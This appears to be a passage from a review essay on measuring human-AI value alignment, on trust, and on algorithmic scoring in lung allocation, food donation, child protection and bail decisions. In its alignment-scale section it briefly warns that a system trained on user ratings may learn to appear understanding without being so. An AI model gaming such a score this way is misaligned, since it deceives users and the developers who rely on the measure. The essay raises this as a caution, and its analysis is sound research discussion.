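Another measure of alignment is the person's own impression. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for this in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They began with 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires, cut them to 106 with the help of experts, and asked about 600 people to rate those after watching or reading about an AI system. The final version has 13 statements. Eight concern value understanding, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other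 five concern value manifestation, or whether the system's actions reflect what the user wants, and are worded negatively, for example "led me away from what I wanted".

People answer each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers subtract answers to negative statements from 6, so that a higher score always means more alignment. They then average the scores within each group of statements, and average those two results to get an overall score. Suppose a medic answers 4 to every statement about understanding and to every negative statement. She scores 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, which gives an overall score of 3. The overall score doesn't show that she feels understood but rejects what the machine does, so Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores.

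The scale detects differences in behaviour. People gave higher scores to a car that waited for oncoming traffic than to one that made a risky turn, and to a travel assistant that planned a trip to London in England than to one that chose London, Ontario by mistake. However, the second comparison shows that the scale doesn't separate different priorities from simple errors. The assistant that chose Ontario also ignored the user's budget, but picking the wrong city was a misunderstanding. Both parts of the scale also correlate with trust (0.64 for manifestation and 0.60 for understanding), so an experiment using it to test whether perceived alignment leads to trust would partly be comparing two similar impressions.

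Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers could use the scale to train AI systems, but warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to appear understanding without being so. They recommend combining the scale with behavioural measures that don't depend on the user's impression. Scores also depend on who fills in the form. In one of their scenarios, a care robot enforced the purchaser's health goals against the will of the person it looked after, and those two people would presumably rate it very differently.

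### Trust and performance

Trust is useful when it leads people to make better decisions. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describe research in which some AI tools improved clinicians' decisions and others didn't, for reasons that are not always clear. A study can establish complementarity only if it compares the team with both the human alone and the machine alone. Bhat and colleagues, McVay and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues report neither comparison, so their results can't show whether alignment produces complementarity.

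In Bhat and colleagues' model of behaviour, as in Amin and colleagues' model, a person's accuracy is an average of the machine's and her own, weighted by how often she follows the machine. More trust therefore helps only if the machine is more accurate than she is. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own, and her trust rises from 0.42 to 0.65, as it did between the non-learner and the adaptive learner. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises from 84.2% to 86.5%. With one that is right 70% of the time, it falls from 75.8% to 73.5%. If she trusts the second machine more because it shares her priorities, alignment has made her decisions worse, even though the machine's objective matches hers exactly.

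In this model, the team can never do better than its better member. Complementarity requires her to trust the machine more in the cases where it is more reliable than she is. Suppose that in half the cases the machine is right 95% of the time and she is right 70%, while in the other half the machine is right 60% of the time and she is right 90%. Alone, the machine is right in 77.5% of all cases and she in 80%. If she follows it only in the first half, the team is right in 92.5%. She can't tell which half a case belongs to just from knowing that the machine shares her values.

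Herrmann and colleagues set a still higher standard for trusting a machine with every kind of problem, requiring near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in the machine's knowledge, which a person will rarely have. The medics in DARPA's study saw decisions that revealed the machines' priorities, but they had no record of how patients fared.

None of these experiments shows that alignment causes people to trust machines too much. In Bhat and colleagues' study, the adaptive machine gave people advice that suited them better, so they had reason to trust it more. But trust could rise in the same way even if the machine was bad at detecting gunmen, as long as it shared their priorities. To test this, researchers would have to vary alignment and accuracy separately, giving some people an aligned but inaccurate machine and others an accurate but misaligned one. If people made more mistakes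 by following the aligned machine, alignment would be leading them to trust it more than its performance justifies. In a triage version, researchers could also compare how long casualties from each unit waited, which neither trust ratings nor overall accuracy would show.

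## Systems in use: organ allocation, food donation, child protection and bail

Since March 2023, the United States has used a weighted sum to rank patients for donor lungs. It chose the weights partly by asking patients, doctors and members of the public what mattered to them. The heart policy that Zilberstein and colleagues built, by contrast, has been used only in simulation.

### From distance zones to a single score

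Before then, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules for allocating organs, sorted lung candidates into 36 classes by features such as age, blood type and distance from the donor. A medical score ranked candidates within each class but could not move anyone into a higher class. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, point out that a patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of one 249 miles away with a closer blood match, even if the first patient was much sicker.

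Nobody had chosen weights for this lung allocation system, but its rankings implied some. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, estimated them by fitting a choice model to records of past rankings, much as a machine might infer a medic's weights from her decisions. For adult donors, the weights were 81% for distance, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for the candidate's age.

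The new system, called continuous distribution, gives each candidate a score from 0 to 100 for each donor. The score is a weighted average of nine ratings, also from 0 to 100. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient with an urgency rating of 75.608 gets 18.9 points for it. Each rating is calculated from medical facts using its own curve. The urgency curve is steepest for the sickest patients, because one day is a quarter of the remaining time for someone with four days left, but only 1% for someone with 100 days. The rating for expected survival after the transplant rises linearly, up to five years.

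### How the analytic hierarchy process produces weights

To choose the weights, the OPTN's lung committee used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare attributes two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and eight times as important as efficient delivery, and that survival is three times as important as efficiency. (These answers are invented.)

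| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2.52 | 62.8% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 28.5% |
| Efficiency | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.35 | 8.6% |

Dividing each geometric mean by the sum of them all gives the weights. The answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first and third imply that urgency is six times as important as efficiency, not eight. The method spreads the discrepancy over all the weights and can also measure how inconsistent a person's answers are. With the six attributes in the lung exercise, a person makes at most 15 comparisons.

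The questions are easy to answer partly because they don't specify the size of the differences being compared. "Efficiency" could mean the difference between 50 and 100 miles or between 100 and 3,000, and someone who pictures the longer trip has reason to give efficiency more weight. The committee seems to have been aware of this problem, since OPTN (2020) records a meeting about "exchange rates" between attributes two days before the members were due to repeat the exercise themselves.

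The 196 people who took part in the public exercise had seen it on the OPTN's website or heard about it through emails and presentations, so they were not a random sample. They generally gave efficiency a low priority, except those who worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals. The committee's answers come from slides by OPTN (2021), and the last column shows a later revision.

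| Attribute | Public exercise | Committee's AHP | Adopted in 2021 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | about 25% | 29% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | about 25% | 13% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biological disadvantage | unclear | 17% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Under 18 | 20% | 31% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Previously donated an organ | about 12% | 4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 6% | 10% | 15% |

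Biological disadvantage covers blood type, height and antibodies that rule out many donors. Miller and Alcorn put its weight in the public exercise at about 40%, which cannot be right if the other five weights add up to 92%.

Zilberstein and colleagues object that AHP collects preferences about patients' attributes instead of the system's results. The committee partly made up for this by simulating the results of ten sets of weights before deciding. It also used an analysis by MIT researchers, which suggested that a weight above 10% for blood type might leave patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B. The committee gave previous donors less weight than the public wanted, because previous donors rarely need a lung.

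The simulations also showed what efficiency would cost. The three right-hand columns give equal weight to survival before and after the transplant:

| Simulated result | Old policy | Efficiency at 10% | At 15% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Median distance, nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |
| Lungs expected to travel by air | 81% | 79% | 73% | 69% |

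Giving waiting-list survival twice the weight of survival after transplant would have cut deaths on the list further, to 231. The committee preferred equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplant, and because the public had favoured them.

### Fewer deaths, and an error for blood type O

In the first year of continuous distribution, the lung transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. The rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* reports that six-month survival after transplant did not change, that children's mortality on the list stayed about the same, and that all the previous donors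 on the list (fewer than ten) received transplants.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't separate the effect of the score from everything else that changed. The simulations had predicted a slightly lower transplant rate, because less urgent patients would wait longer. The rate rose instead, so something the simulations left out, such as the supply of donor lungs, probably changed. The score is a more plausible cause of the fall in deaths than of the rise in transplants, because a better ranking can direct lungs to patients who would otherwise die soon but can't increase the number of lungs. Six months is also too short to test a score that rewards expected survival over five years.

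Monitoring of the new score's first three months showed an unexpected fall in the share of lung transplants going to patients with blood type O. People with this blood type, who make up nearly half the US population, can receive lungs only from type O donors, while people of any blood type can receive type O lungs. The old rules generally offered lungs first to patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's. OPTN (2023) explained that the new score dropped this priority and gave extra points to patients who were less likely to find a compatible donor. Patients with other blood types could now compete for type O lungs, and the extra points evidently did too little to offset this.

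The size of the harm is in dispute. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the OPTN estimated type O patients received about 35 fewer transplants than expected, while a University of Colorado team calculated 138. The OPTN's figure covers the first three months, but the error lasted more than six, which may explain part of the difference.

The correction took effect on 27 September 2023. It gave type O patients 5 points, type B 2.2382, type A 0.3032 and type AB none, according to UNOS, which ran the system under contract. The weight for blood type stayed at 5%, and only the curve changed. The public had asked for more help for patients who are hard to match, but the earlier curve, which they never voted on, gave the largest such group less. Type O transplants rose after the correction, although the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds that type O patients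 are still at a disadvantage. It also finds that access seems to have improved for women and for short patients, who need small lungs.

### Skipping the list, and new weights

Procurement organisations also sometimes depart from the score and offer a lung to someone further down the list, which the OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. About 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. One member of the lung committee gave the time it takes to follow the list as a reason. The first offers allow an hour for a reply and each later candidate gets 30 minutes, so working through the top 20 can take 11 hours. Nearby hospitals may be quicker to deal with.

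In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, linked the rise in out-of-sequence cases to the new score. It wanted the score to favour nearby patients more, so that staff would have less reason to skip patients on the list. The lung committee considered this on 17 November. Its simulations, summarised in OPTN (2025), suggested that a 15% weight on efficiency with a new distance curve would cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the list would rise slightly, though by less than the margin of error, and children and the shortest patients might get fewer transplants. Twelve members voted to keep the current weights and watch the trend, because out-of-sequence cases were already falling. Asked which change they would choose if they had to, nine picked the 15% option and three abstained.

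Three days later the OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 to adopt a weight of 15% as an emergency action. The change took effect in May 2026 and will expire after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent.

The other weights all shrink in proportion, so OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes a change of only a point or two for most of them. The effect is larger when a nearby patient competes with a distant one. Let E be a patient's efficiency rating and M the weighted average of all their other ratings:

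old score = 0.10·E + 0.90·M

new score = 0.15·E + 0.85·M

In an invented example, a nearby patient has E = 90 and M = 40, and a distant patient with greater medical need has E = 50 and M = 45. The distant patient would have won by 45.5 to 45.0 before the change and would now lose by 45.75 to 47.5. One point of efficiency used to offset 0.11 points of everything else and now offsets 0.18, an increase of 59%. A study in the journal *CHEST*, as reported by Respiratory Therapy, estimated that the change would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates, with type O patients among those affected more.

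Supporters argue that skipping the list is itself unfair to patients at the top of it. Thomas Kaleekal, a doctor who sits on the lung committee, said that out-of-sequence cases fell sharply once officials started watching, which he considers consistent with favouritism towards some hospitals. He also said that long journeys burden small hospitals more. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups objected that the board had overruled its experts and acted without a public comment period. A patient who had waited more than three years wrote that the change would move him down the list.

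One committee member noted that nobody knows whether being skipped raises a patient's risk of dying, so both sides lack an important piece of evidence. The public exercise supported 10% for efficiency, but the board could quickly replace that figure without repeating the exercise.

### Hearts and kidneys

The OPTN planned to move every organ to continuous distribution, but by November 2025 it had paused the work on organs other than lungs. At the meeting where it changed the lung weights, the board also discussed how that decision would affect restarting the paused work (OPTN, 2025). A working group was drafting a faster way to place kidneys.

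Zilberstein and colleagues say continuous distribution is still under consideration for hearts. A rival proposal would rank heart patients mainly by a new prediction of how soon they would die without a transplant, based on five laboratory measurements and whether the patient depends on any of four devices. According to HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026), the prediction distinguishes patients at higher and lower risk better than the current six urgency levels do (an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.69, where 0.5 is chance). In a replay of past allocations, the new ranking put sicker people first, with a six-week death rate without a transplant of 15.7% among first-ranked patients, up from 11.2%.

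Predicting risk does not require eliciting people's weights, but ranking patients by predicted risk is still a value choice. Respondents to a survey by Zilberstein and colleagues gave more weight to life years gained than to survival on the waiting list, and the sickest patient would not always gain the most years.

### Food deliveries decided by vote

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and take it to places such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff had to decide who should get each donation. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build an algorithm for this decision.

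Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since they last received a donation. A program fitted a linear model to the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare how it and the fitted model ranked recipients, and keep the one that represented them better. This let them notice when a model did not match their views, which the lung exercise did not allow.

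For every donation, each person's model ranks all the recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave nearly half of the total to the organisation's staff. Suppose the votes of staff count for 45%, those of recipients for 25%, volunteers 20% and donors 10%, and there are three pantries (the rankings and weights are invented):

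| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | poor and distant | middling | rich and near |
| Recipients | middling | poor and distant | rich and near |
| Volunteers and donors | rich and near | middling | poor and distant |

If a first-place ranking earns two points and a second-place ranking earns one, the middling pantry scores 1.25, the poor one 1.15 and the rich one 0.60. Only the recipients rank the middling pantry first, but it wins because nobody ranks it last. The algorithm gives staff a short list, and a person makes the final choice.

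Lee and colleagues interviewed participants and compared the algorithm's choices for past donations with those staff had made. Participants felt that the models represented them and thought the process was fair. The algorithm would have sent more food to poorer areas without longer journeys. Because this result comes from replaying old records, it does not show whether staff would follow the list or whether people in those areas would eat better. The comparison also revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding, which they could correct even without the algorithm.

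### Child-protection screeners and a risk score

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, screeners take calls about possible child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, using public records to predict whether a child will later be removed from home. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

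De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault to test whether the screeners noticed mistakes. For a time, the tool had displayed wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* recalculates those scores and compares the screeners' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected versions. The screeners had changed their behaviour after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required approval.

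The screeners may not have recognised the errors. They may have given more weight to the caller's account and the family's file when the score didn't match them. Doing so protects families only when the screener has information that contradicts the score. If the police report one neighbourhood more readily than another, both the file and the score will reflect it.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of decisions in the same county. If decisions had followed the score alone, the share of Black children whose cases were investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Under the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limits.

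This is good evidence that people narrowed the gap compared with full automation. It doesn't show that screeners with the tool produce a smaller gap than screeners without it, because the comparison was with a hypothetical policy of obeying the score. The measure is also demographic parity, so a smaller gap could mean fewer needless investigations of Black families or more children left in danger. The results on accuracy were mixed.

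Overrides can also widen a racial gap. Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but allowed judges to override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges overrode the default more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score. Screeners in Pittsburgh and judges in Kentucky both had the final word, so knowing that a person makes the final decision is little help in predicting whether a system will be fair.

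An error in a formula is easier to find than a pattern in human overrides. The error in the blood-type curve affected every type O patient in the country in the same direction, and monitoring detected it within three months. Each override affects one family or one defendant, often for an unrecorded reason, so a pattern may take years to become visible.

### A judge with and without a score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used random assignment, unlike the child-protection studies and the lung reports. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release newly arrested people on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. In a random half of about 1,900 cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of missing court or committing another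 crime.

Seeing the score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were some hints that the judge became more lenient with women, whatever their risk, and stricter with men whom the score rated as risky. Existing racial differences hardly changed.

To judge fairness, Imai and colleagues grouped defendants by how they would behave under each possible decision. Some would commit a crime only if released, some would either way, and some would not commit one at all. On this view, a fair judge treats people in the same group alike, whatever their sex or race. By this standard, the score seemed to increase bias against men. But the estimates rest on statistical assumptions because nobody can observe which group a person belongs to. Imai and colleagues therefore call the evidence suggestive.

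Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* They compared the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone, as a test of complementarity requires. The judge was no more accurate with the score than without it, and following the score without a judge would have been worse. An earlier version of the paper also found that the score recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. The judge therefore prevented some harm by not following it.

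### When the decision-maker has seen the score before

The Dane County trial randomised cases, so the same judge saw the score in some cases and not in others. Wang and Baiocchi argue in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (July 2026) that such a design can give the wrong answer, because people change as they use a tool. They may start to follow it blindly, start to ignore its alerts, or learn when to trust it. What they learn also affects their decisions in cases where they don't see it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with this.

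They separate four effects. The table gives the share of wrong decisions by an imaginary judge who gradually stops thinking for herself:

| Earlier cases in which she saw the score | Score hidden in this case | Score shown in this case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 25% |
| Half | 31% | 29% |
| All | 32% | 33% |

The immediate effect is the fall from 30% to 25% when she first sees the score. The habituation effect is the rise from 25% to 33% as she gets used to it. The global effect combines the two, a rise from 30% to 33%, and is the change a court would see if it introduced the score for every case. The skilling effect is the difference between never having seen the score and losing it after getting used to it, a rise from 30% to 32%.

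If she saw the score in a random half of cases during a trial, the error rate would be 29% with the score and 31% without it, so the score would appear to reduce errors by two percentage points. But introducing it in every case would increase errors by three percentage points.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the decision-makers instead. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. Their simulations show that this removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise. Dividing decision-makers into users and non-users can measure the global effect more efficiently, but not the other three effects. Both designs would require a court to have many judges, and Dane County's trial had one.

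None of this proves the bail results are wrong. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no sign of it, but acknowledged that the test might have missed an effect. A judge whom the score hardly influenced may also have had little to get used to.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who releases someone finds out whether that person is arrested again. If she demands bail and the person stays in jail, nobody learns what would have happened after release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment solves part of it, as Ben-Michael and colleagues showed. Suppose a trial has 1,000 cases in each arm (the figures are invented):

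| Result | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, arrested again | 140 | 150 |
| Released, not arrested again | 560 | 570 |
| Bail, so outcome after release unknown | 300 | 280 |

Let N be the number of people in each arm who would stay out of trouble if released. N is unknown but, chance aside, the same in both arms. The judge imposed needless bail on N − 560 people when deciding alone and on N − 570 with the score. So whatever N is, the score led to ten fewer needless bail decisions and ten more mistaken releases.

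The false-positive rate is harder to estimate because it requires N itself. All 300 people with bail might have reoffended, or none of them, so N is between 560 and 860. The judge's false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 300/860, or 35%. To find out whether the rate is equal for black and white defendants, a researcher has to compare two such ranges, which may well overlap. Predicting what would happen if the score replaced the judge is just as hard, since using the score would mean releasing some people she held.

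Data on outcomes are also incomplete in child protection, because the county learns less about children whose cases it doesn't investigate. The tool predicts removal from home, which is a decision by officials and not a direct measure of harm. In lung allocation, doctors see how long patients live after a transplant but not how long those patients would have lived without one.

Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers can narrow the range. Suppose a second judge gets a comparable set of 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 670 are not arrested again. N must then be between 670 and 770, so the first judge's false-positive rate is between 16% and 27%. This works only if the two judges get similar cases, and it still doesn't show how many of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained would have been arrested again if released.
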